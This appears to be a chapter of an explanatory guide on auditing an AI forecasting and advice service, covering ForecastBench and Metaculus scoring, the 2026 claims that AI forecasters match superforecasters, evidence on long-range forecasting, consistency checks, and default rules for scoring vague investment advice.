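The model assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone, which may not hold here. The reference model learned nothing after 2027, so it may have struggled in 2029 because its knowledge was old. The questions would then look harder than they were, and the new version of Halyard would get too much credit. In *The Copier Line*, an independent reanalysis of the public test ForecastBench, Dominus (2026) notes that the test's organizers stop using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff.

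### Missing forecasts

Some systems skip questions, and how the auditor fills the gaps affects whether skipping improves their scores. If the auditor averages only the answers a system gave, its owner can get a good score by having it answer only the easy questions.

The original rules of ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) required every model to answer every question. If a model missed a question from a prediction market, it received the crowd's forecast. Karger and colleagues conceded that this might seem too generous, but they did not want to give an advantage to anyone who copied forecasts from the market's website. The rule also meant that a system less accurate than the crowd could improve its score by skipping those questions. An auditor who fills in Halyard's missing forecasts with the market price creates the same incentive.

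Filling in missing forecasts with 50 percent mostly removes the incentive to skip questions. Each missing forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.25, and a forecaster whose probabilities are sound can expect to do no worse than that by answering honestly. Dominus reports that by August 2026 ForecastBench filled in missing forecasts this way and listed only models that had answered at least 95 percent of the questions.

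Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, so a missed question counts as zero, the score of an average entrant. Skipping questions therefore costs a strong bot points but may help a weak one. In spring 2026, two bots would have placed in the top five by average score, but they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions and finished 21st and 41st. Metaculus prefers the sum because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions.

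### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software writes half of them, the "dataset questions", from templates and published statistics. One was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. Systems forecast each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years away. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Some are about one-off events, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally in the overall score (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025).

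The institute picks the questions ten days before the forecasts are due and records the market price at that time. On the main "tournament" leaderboard, systems can see this price and use any tools. A separate leaderboard covers models that get neither the price nor any tools.

For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty with a two-way model. For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, it estimates difficulty as the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If a system gave 80 percent to an event that happened, the system's squared error is 0.04. If the market price was 70 percent, the market's squared error is 0.09, and the system's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the system's forecast was more accurate than the market price.

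The institute tested this adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This result supports the method only for forecasters and questions that resemble the simulated ones.

A new system has to wait 50 days before it appears on the tournament leaderboard, because the institute found earlier results too unreliable. A preliminary leaderboard shows scores after about ten days, using only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the human experts on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, three of them had fallen below the experts as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

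### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 ForecastBench has reported its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The index gives 50 to a forecaster who always answers 50 percent and 100 to one with perfect foresight. It is easier to read than a Brier score, but it is not a proper scoring rule.

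On a single question, the index rewards exaggeration. The square root of a squared gap is just the gap, so the index rises at a constant rate as the forecast moves toward the outcome. A forecaster that believes an event is 70 percent likely expects an index of 58 if it forecasts 70 percent. If it forecasts 100 percent, it gets 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for an expected index of 70.

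Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was proper, but corrected this after two readers objected. They also showed that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, and an average over many independent questions varies little with luck. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is very close to honest forecasting. The systems also rank in the same order on both scales.

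The choice of scale affects predictions about when AI will catch up with human experts. In early 2026 the institute drew a straight line through the best models' past results and extended it to the experts' level. The projected date was March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the Brier Index.

### The parity claim of July 2026

The human experts on ForecastBench are superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 they led the tournament leaderboard with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

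GPT-4.5 earned part of its score by repeating the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and Bastani and colleagues found that 26 of its 122 market forecasts matched the price exactly.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

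The institute tested whether each leading system differed from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear 41 percent of the time. The data are compatible with parity, but also with a modest difference that the test was too weak to detect.

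The Forecasting Research Institute listed similar caveats. Many confidence intervals overlapped, the results could change as more questions resolved, and the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024. It promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

No results from that round appear to have been public by early December. On November 19 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement for ForecastBench.

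### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to dispute the claim. Its *Not So Fast* argued that the institute had compared improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters who made them had rarely updated their answers and had worked mostly alone, although earlier research found that teams do better.

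Good Judgment also objected that AI developers now know which data series the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. Its other complaint was that about eight people answered each question in the test, while it uses at least 16 even for its simplest commissions.

It also cited a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but no better. The system's explanations described heavy reliance on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. However, the test was a backtest and covered a narrow subject with only a few decisions a year.

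The age of the human forecasts weakens the comparison. None of the leading AI systems answered the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. For market questions, the adjustment assumes that beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since then, the comparison favors the humans, and the reverse is true if they have become less accurate.

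A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post complained that the institute was unfair to AI because it compared single models with the median of several people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's forecast. This complaint is about what the benchmark should measure. A customer who can hire a team of superforecasters, for example, wants to know how AI compares with the team. The complaint does not apply to Cassi AI's system, which also combines several forecasts.

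### Can any entry beat the market?

In August 2026, Dominus examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The July announcement had compared AI systems with superforecasters, and Dominus compared both with the market.

Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus gives these two results more weight than a search through 527 entries would normally justify, because others had singled them out before the analysis.

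The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that had resolved, and the market's was 0.1003, which gave the superforecasters an advantage of 0.0173. Cassi AI's advantage was 0.0220, on different questions.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, which is slightly inaccurate. The test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so an entry that merely copied the price in its prompt would have lost by a small margin. Dominus also found that 204 of the 273 systems on the published leaderboard, about three quarters, scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

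Most entries do badly because the score compares them with the market. The adjustment subtracts the market's squared error on every question, so a system that repeats the latest price gets exactly zero. A system can do better only by departing from the price in the right direction often enough, and most models made their forecasts worse when they departed from it. The institute had run its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the recorded price. The typical model scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

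The superforecasters had the price as well. One wrote that the current market price of 36 percent seemed about right.

### Why the superforecasters' score fell

Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' published index for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The cause was the way ForecastBench turns an adjusted score into an index:

Published index = (1 − √(A + C)) × 100

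Here A is the forecaster's average score relative to the market, and C is the market's average squared error across all market questions. The institute adds C because A can be negative, and a negative number has no real square root. C rose by 37 percent as new questions resolved, because markets had been less accurate on them.

| | Early April 2026 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market (A) | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
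| Market's average squared error (C) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The same change hid most of AI's progress. The best AI system had an index of 75.8 in April, and Cassi AI's had 76.6 in August, an apparent gain of less than one point. But the April leader was roughly level with the market, while Cassi AI's system beat the market by 0.022. With April's value of C, Cassi AI's index would have been about 81.5.

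Since C is the same for everyone on a given day, it cannot change the ranking. The drift therefore did not cause Cassi AI's lead over the superforecasters on market questions. Auditors comparing results from different dates should use the adjusted scores, or keep C fixed and say so.

Dominus also checked whether the adjustment treats hard and easy questions alike. When the market's squared error rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.07. An entry with a disproportionate share of questions where the market's error was high would therefore look better than it should. The superforecasters had a different mix of questions from the AI systems, but correcting for this raised their advantage only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

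### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus avoids much of this extrapolation by having people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. Its spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, on topics such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of gasoline. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy on the site, answered 99 of the questions.

The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts, so they could not copy them.

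Metaculus then compared two teams. The ten professionals formed one, and the ten best bots on the other 198 questions formed the other. Choosing the bots on separate questions meant that luck on the 99 shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. The head-to-head score for an event that happened was:

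Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 corresponds to the bots giving 79 percent to an outcome the professionals gave 80 percent. A year earlier the bots averaged −20.03, which corresponds to giving the same outcome about 65 percent.

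The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots led by 3.47 points on numerical questions and trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These subsets are small, and Metaculus warns against relying on them. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

The summer results were closer still. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bot team averaged −0.26 and that only four professionals beat every bot. These newer contests make one of Good Judgment's arguments out of date. In July it cited the professionals' large margins in earlier seasons, before Metaculus published the spring results in September.

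### Why the verdicts differ

Metaculus announced that professionals had beaten the bots, but not by a statistically significant margin, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. These conclusions differ partly in wording, because neither organization could show a difference between humans and AI. Metaculus, whose one-sided p-value was 0.247 in the spring, reported which side had the better average and added that the result did not prove a tie.

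The two tests also measured different things, as the table shows.

| | ForecastBench, July 2026 | Metaculus, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasts | Superforecasters in July 2024, mostly working alone | Professionals during the contest, able to confer |
| Questions that humans and leading AI systems share | None | 99 |
| AI forecasts | Individual entries | A team of ten bots |
| Help from a crowd | The prompt could include a market price | The professionals' forecasts stayed hidden |
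| Types of question | Yes-or-no | Yes-or-no, numerical and multiple-choice |
| Scoring rule | Brier score with difficulty adjustment | Log score |

Several of these differences could change which forecaster wins. A system that is good at making small corrections to a market price may do well on ForecastBench but struggle to forecast without one. Log scores punish overconfidence more severely than Brier scores do. The professionals at Metaculus were also able to confer, which Good Judgment says the superforecasters could not do.

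The Metaculus comparison is a more direct test of whether current bots match current human experts, because it doesn't rely on forecasts from 2024. But it used only 99 questions, so the confidence interval was wide enough to include a small advantage for either side. ForecastBench covers far more AI forecasts, but these can't make up for having superforecaster predictions on only 57 resolved market questions.

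The Metaculus Cup, a separate Metaculus tournament, ranks people and bots together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026, while that summer's contest was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasting and came third in the spring cup. Reaching the top ten is different from matching a team of professionals, because the cup ranks people individually, without the benefit of combining their forecasts.

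## Forecasts that take years to resolve

In 2026 a customer asks Halyard whether a fusion plant will be supplying a country's grid by 2036, and Halyard gives a probability of 20 percent. The company will replace the model long before anyone can score that forecast, but the customer wants to know now whether to rely on it.

ForecastBench's first three-year forecasts resolve in 2027 and its first ten-year forecasts in 2034. For now, the evidence on how well anyone can forecast that far ahead comes from human forecasters.

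### How accuracy falls with distance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political forecasts, most of them for one, three or five years ahead. Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, and how quickly it fell depended on the subject and the period. Experts struggled to beat base rates on subjects such as leadership changes.

In a side exercise, 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes over the same periods. The last forecasts resolved in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares specialists in each subject with the other forecasters. The table gives their Brier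 scores. The base-rate rows show the score from assigning every country the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
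| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Every score gets worse at longer horizons, but some of that is unrelated to skill. Few countries change in five years and more do in 25, and rare events leave less room for error. Comparing the forecasters' error with the base rate's is more informative. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error at 25 years was still only half the base rate's.

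A second measure shows how reliably forecasters gave higher probabilities to the countries that changed, with 1 for perfect sorting and 0.5 for guesswork. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by the same researchers to their commentators, reports that the nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while scores on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. One commentator attributed the difference to nuclear programs having a short list of requirements that a specialist can track, whereas borders change for too many different reasons.

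The nuclear result rests on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 percent of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they concede that they posed easy questions in a calm period of history. Their figures probably overstate how accurate long-range forecasting is in general.

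### Whether a short record predicts a long one

If short-range accuracy predicted long-range accuracy, the auditor could judge Halyard's fusion forecast by Halyard's record on three-month questions. Tetlock's data give this limited support. The nuclear specialists were ahead at every forecast length, while the border specialists had no lead at any length. But this compares only two subjects, and the forecasts overlap, since a country that went nuclear within five years also counted as a hit at 10 and 25 years.

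The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put it at 11 percent within 25 years and the others put it at 18 percent. No one used one in that time, so the specialists scored better. Their estimates for the century to 2097 were 40 and 42 percent, so close that knowing who had been more accurate so far would barely change anyone's estimate. A nuclear war in 2005 would also have reversed the ranking.

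The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament is a larger test whose questions are still resolving. Between June and October 2022, it collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity by 2100. By the organizers' 2025 review, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

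Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

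The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. This means only that the accurate forecasters did not share a view of those risks that a customer could adopt. The finding can't show whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts, because nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a first direct comparison between accuracy at two or three years and accuracy at eight.

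Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that identified superforecasters used questions that would resolve soon, about events the question writers thought were between 10 and 90 percent likely. They add that nobody has tested whether the same methods of selecting and training forecasters help with rare catastrophes, and that the benefit should shrink as events become rarer.

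### Shorter questions linked to the long one

An auditor who can't wait until 2036 can ask Halyard to forecast earlier milestones. Suppose Halyard gives a 30 percent chance that some fusion machine will deliver net electricity by 2031. It puts the chance of a grid-connected plant by 2036 at 50 percent if that happens and 7 percent if it doesn't. These answers are consistent with its headline forecast, because 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07 is about 0.20. In 2031 the auditor can score the 30 percent forecast and check whether Halyard's latest forecast for 2036 has moved toward 50 percent if a machine has delivered net electricity, or toward 7 percent if none has.

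Scoring only the first step of a forecast measures skill on that step alone. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both see an 18 percent chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years. The first gives the regime a 20 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90 percent chance of getting the bomb. The second reverses the two numbers. The regime did survive, and it tested a weapon in 2006. The first forecaster's squared error on survival is 0.64 and the second's is 0.01. These errors are reversed for the question of whether the regime, having survived, would get the bomb. An auditor who scored only the survival question would have strongly preferred the second forecaster, although both had given the same 18 percent forecast.

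Linked questions, which ask about intermediate steps toward a long-term outcome, work best when the auditor covers several steps and asks at the start how likely the outcome is if each step does or does not happen. Otherwise, the company can later claim that a step it forecast wrongly did not matter to the outcome.

### Scoring against a later market price

Until a question resolves, the auditor can treat a later market price or crowd forecast as a provisional answer. Karger and colleagues did this in ForecastBench's early results, scoring market questions against the crowd's latest forecast and switching to the real outcome once it was known. If Halyard forecasts 20 percent in 2026 and the market price is 35 percent in 2028, Halyard's interim score is (0.35 − 0.20)², or 0.0225.

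The interim score rewards a forecast of the price. If Halyard states q and the later price is m, its expected score is:

Expected interim score = variance of m + (q − expected m)²

Halyard does best by stating the price it expects the market to show in 2028. If the market is well informed, that price will be close to the true probability and will reflect two more years of news. A market on a distant event may not be well informed, because few traders will tie up money until 2036 to correct a price that is a few points off.

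A system that is more accurate than the market will score poorly for years if its interim scores are based on the market price. Suppose Halyard forecasts a 60 percent chance that the plant will open, while the market price stays at 20 percent. Halyard's interim score, the squared difference between the two, is 0.16, and a rival that copied the price gets a perfect zero. If the plant then opens, Halyard's final score is 0.16 and the rival's is 0.64.

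In ForecastBench's early results, some models saw the crowd's forecast in their prompts, and crowd forecasts also served as the provisional answers to unresolved questions. An auditor can reduce this problem by waiting at least a year before taking the interim price, and by comparing Halyard with a baseline that repeats the price from the day of the forecast. Halyard then gets credit only for anticipating how the price moved.

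### Checking that probabilities fit together

Some errors show up immediately. Suppose Halyard gives a 40 percent chance that an event will happen by 2030 and, in a separate session, a 30 percent chance that it will happen by 2035. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so the second number shouldn't be lower. If Halyard had to trade at those prices, using contracts that pay $1 if the event happens by the given year, a customer could sell it the 2030 contract for 40 cents, buy the 2035 contract for 30 cents, and profit whatever happened.

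| When the event happens | Result on the 2030 contract | Result on the 2035 contract | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | −60 cents | +70 cents | 10 cents |
| From 2031 to 2035 | +40 cents | +70 cents | 110 cents |
| Later or never | +40 cents | −30 cents | 10 cents |

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this guaranteed profit as a general measure of inconsistency, calculating it for a market whose prices follow a logarithmic formula. They count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the pair above would fail with a score of about 0.011. They tested forecasters built on eight language models against ten consistency rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the rule that covers deadlines in 27 percent of cases on questions from forecasting platforms and 18 percent on questions written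 from news articles.

They also tested whether consistent models were more accurate, using questions that resolved within a few months. The best sign of accuracy was how well a model followed the rule that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. Scores on that rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The rule that covers deadlines is the most natural check for long-range forecasts, but it was one of the weaker signs of accuracy, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.21. Part of every correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

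A consistent forecaster can still be inaccurate. A system that answers 50 percent to everything passes several of the rules. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the rules it had adjusted for, but not reliably more accurate. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had already warned against trusting a model just because it passes simple checks.

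*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two of the simple checks, so these checks may no longer separate good systems from mediocre ones. Researchers can still apply them to forecasts over any time horizon. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models about a share's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. Nobody can foresee such a return, so the test measures how well a model handles probabilities and provides little evidence of its foresight.

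An auditor should also distinguish strict rules from rules of thumb. If the risk of an event is 10 percent in each five-year period, it compounds to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, over ten years and to 41 percent over 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who began at 10 percent or more ended up below the compounded figure. They may have failed to adjust for the longer period, but a sensible forecaster who expected the risk to fade would also end up below it.

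### Predicting a skilled group's answer

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict one another's forecasts. The organizer divides people with strong records into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. If someone expects the other group to work carefully, their best strategy is to work out the answer carefully too.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could soon be checked. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as oil prices and Covid cases. The researchers offered one group prizes for Brier accuracy, offered a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third group that its forecasts would not be scored. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was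 −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the unscored group. The first two were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the unscored group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

That experiment covered less than four weeks. In a longer exercise, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American Covid deaths under various policies in 2020 and 2021. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined median for deaths in 2021, assuming no change in policy, was about 110,000, far below the actual number, which had reached 317,000 by the end of September.

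The method also has theoretical weaknesses. If everyone expects the others to be lazy and answer zero, zero wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that one participant whom the others know to be diligent can remove this problem, provided they all expect careful work to lead to the same answer. A forecaster also has a reason to ignore private information, because the other group won't have it. In a survey after the Covid exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

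For an AI audit, the other group must be made up of people, or at least systems built on unrelated models, because copies of one model could predict each other almost perfectly and all be wrong. An auditor could pay a panel of superforecasters to answer Halyard's long-range questions and score Halyard against their median within weeks. This would catch a system that makes wild forecasts, but it could never show that Halyard was better than the panel.

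### Keeping questions answerable for decades

None of these methods replaces the final score, which the auditor can compute only if the question still makes sense at its deadline. For *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old long-range forecasts to check. Muehlhauser found that many were too imprecise to judge and that the forecasters rarely stated how confident they were.

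Forecasting researchers check a question's wording with the clairvoyance test, which it passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Tetlock and colleagues admit that some of their questions failed. They had asked whether countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, but India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring that it had any. They therefore rescored the disputed cases both ways. Counting India as a declared power from 1988 left the five-year scores unchanged, while counting the Chinese–Indian border as changed raised the 25-year error on borders from 0.15 to 0.17. An auditor can also score disputed cases both ways and publish both scores.

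A government may stop publishing the statistic needed to resolve a forecast, or keep publishing it after it becomes unreliable. Question writers should name a substitute source in advance and specify what happens if that source also fails. Canceling the question can bias the track record, because governments have the most reason to stop publishing a figure when it looks bad.

Agencies also revise their figures. If an agency first estimates that an economy grew by 0.1 percent and later estimates that it shrank by 0.1 percent, the answer to "Will there be a recession this quarter?" may change. ForecastBench updates its answers as the data change, which keeps them accurate but means that old scores can change. An auditor who wants a fixed score can specify the first published figure, or the figure on a stated date a year later.

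Some questions need a person to decide the outcome. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Relying on a named judge partly turns the question into a forecast of Bostrom's opinion, and he might decline to answer or die before 2030. An auditor who names a judge should also name a successor.

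The appeal rule also has to be written down before the first forecast. For Halyard, the company and its customers could have 30 days to challenge a decision. Three people with no stake in the result would review the challenge and publish their reasons. They would see the question and the evidence but not the forecasts.

Someone also has to apply these rules when the forecasts resolve. In April 2025, Karger and colleagues reported that a grant would fund ForecastBench until at least mid-2027, seven years before its first ten-year forecasts resolve.

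## Turning advice into something that can be scored

An auditor can score Halyard's forecast of a rate cut as soon as the central bank announces its decision. The advice "Consider moving some of your savings into shares" is harder to score because it gives no amount or date, and the right amount depends on the customer. Advice can also be conditional, as in "sell if you might need the money soon". Any advice has no effect if the customer ignores it.

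### Hulbert's default rules

When a newsletter recommends shares without publishing a model portfolio, Mark Hulbert builds one from its advice. Hulbert Ratings' *Methodology for Dealing with Ambiguous Advice* describes this portfolio as fully invested, with no borrowed money and equal weight in each of the securities that the newsletter currently rates most highly. A newsletter editor who wants something else, such as a fifth of the portfolio in cash, has to say so specifically.

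Equal weighting forces some trades that the newsletter never mentions. Suppose a $10,000 portfolio holds four shares worth $2,500 each, and the newsletter recommends a fifth without saying what to sell. Hulbert sells $500 of each existing share and puts the $2,000 into the new one. Some editors objected that this trims the best performers, breaking the old rule to let profits run. Hulbert answered that he would let profits run if they told their subscribers to do so.

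Even a precise percentage can be ambiguous. Just before the crash of 1987, one newsletter told readers to keep 5 percent of their money in put options, which gain value when prices fall. By mid-November the options had grown to nearly half of the portfolio, and the next issue told readers to "continue" to have 5 percent in them. A subscriber could reasonably have sold most of the options or kept them all.

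Hulbert settles many of these cases by asking what a new subscriber would do. Suppose a newsletter rated IBM a "buy" in January 1980, cut it to a "hold" in February and left it there for years. Only people who subscribed during that month would own the stock, so its later performance doesn't measure what most readers earned.

Hulbert Ratings acknowledges that two subscribers could faithfully follow the same vague advice and get different results. Its rules therefore measure what one reasonable reader would have earned. Their main advantage is that Hulbert adopted them years ago and applies them to every newsletter, so he can't choose an interpretation to suit a particular editor.

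### The dispute over "hold"

When a newsletter downgrades a share from "buy" to "hold", Hulbert sells it. Howard Ruff, who edited *The Ruff Times*, complained that this lowered his results. If he recommended the drug company Squibb at $64 and changed it to a hold at $70, Hulbert would sell at $70 and miss a later rise to $90.

Hulbert replied that he reinvested the proceeds in the shares that Ruff now rated more highly. The rule could therefore hurt Ruff only if his holds did better than his buys. In November 1988, for example, Ruff downgraded several Australian investments because he feared that the Australian dollar might fall. Hulbert believed he was following Ruff's ratings by moving the money into Ruff's current favorites.

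This is a good answer for a new subscriber, who has to choose what to buy, but it is less convincing for someone who already owns the share. Selling may trigger a tax bill and a commission, so an investor can sensibly keep a share they would not buy today. Hulbert's records leave out taxes, which are one of the main reasons for a "hold" rating.

The dispute is easier to settle when the adviser is an AI, because the auditor can send Halyard one client who holds only cash and another who already owns Squibb, and keep a separate record for each.

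### Default rules for an AI adviser

The auditor needs similar rules for Halyard, published before the first question. The table gives one possible set.

| What Halyard does | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Gives a range, such as 20 to 40 percent in shares | Use the midpoint |
| Lists several options without choosing | Ask once, in fixed words, which one it recommends; if it still won't choose, split the money equally |
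| Asks the client a question | Answer from a prepared fact sheet, or say "I don't know" |
| Attaches a condition, such as "sell if the price falls below $40" | Carry it out as written, at the next available price |
| Adds a general warning, such as "consult a professional" | Record the warning and follow the rest of the advice |
| Refuses to advise | Leave the client's portfolio unchanged and report the refusal rate |
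| Gives different answers to identical clients | Follow each answer in a separate portfolio |

The auditor should report results with and without refusals, because a client who already owns an index fund will do quite well if Halyard refuses every time. But some refusals are correct. A service that declines to pick a single share for a customer's entire retirement savings has given better advice than one that picks a share that happens to rise.

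The auditor should not average Halyard's conflicting answers into one portfolio. Suppose Halyard tells one client to hold only shares and an identical client to hold only cash. If shares then fall 20 percent and cash earns 4 percent, one client loses 20 percent and the other gains 4. A blended portfolio would lose 8 percent, which is the correct average, but it would hide that each client's result depended on chance.

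### Standard client profiles

Testing personal advice requires someone to receive it, so researchers have long sent trained actors with prepared stories to human advisers. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent test customers with different existing portfolios to financial advisers. Some had chased recent high returns, a habit that tends to earn advisers money. Others held a lot of their employer's stock, or well-diversified index funds with very low fees.

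The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that served the advisers' own interests. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees. They did this even to clients who arrived with the low-fee portfolio, which a good adviser could have left almost unchanged.

An auditor can give Halyard the same kind of test. One profile might describe a 34-year-old nurse with $20,000 in savings, $6,000 of credit-card debt at 22 percent interest, and a plan to buy a home in three years. The auditor submits the same profile every month from a new account, so any change in the advice comes from Halyard or from market conditions. The auditor also submits profiles that differ from this one in a single fact, such as age or debt, to see whether that fact affects the advice.

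Auditors can score some advice as soon as it is given. Telling the nurse to put all her savings into three shares is poor advice however they perform, because she could get a similar expected return with less risk from a broad fund. Legal and medical profiles can include facts that determine the right answer. If a tenant has 14 days to contest an eviction, a lawyer can check whether the chatbot gives that deadline. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) notes that earlier studies of chatbots' medical and legal advice often found it inaccurate or unfair.

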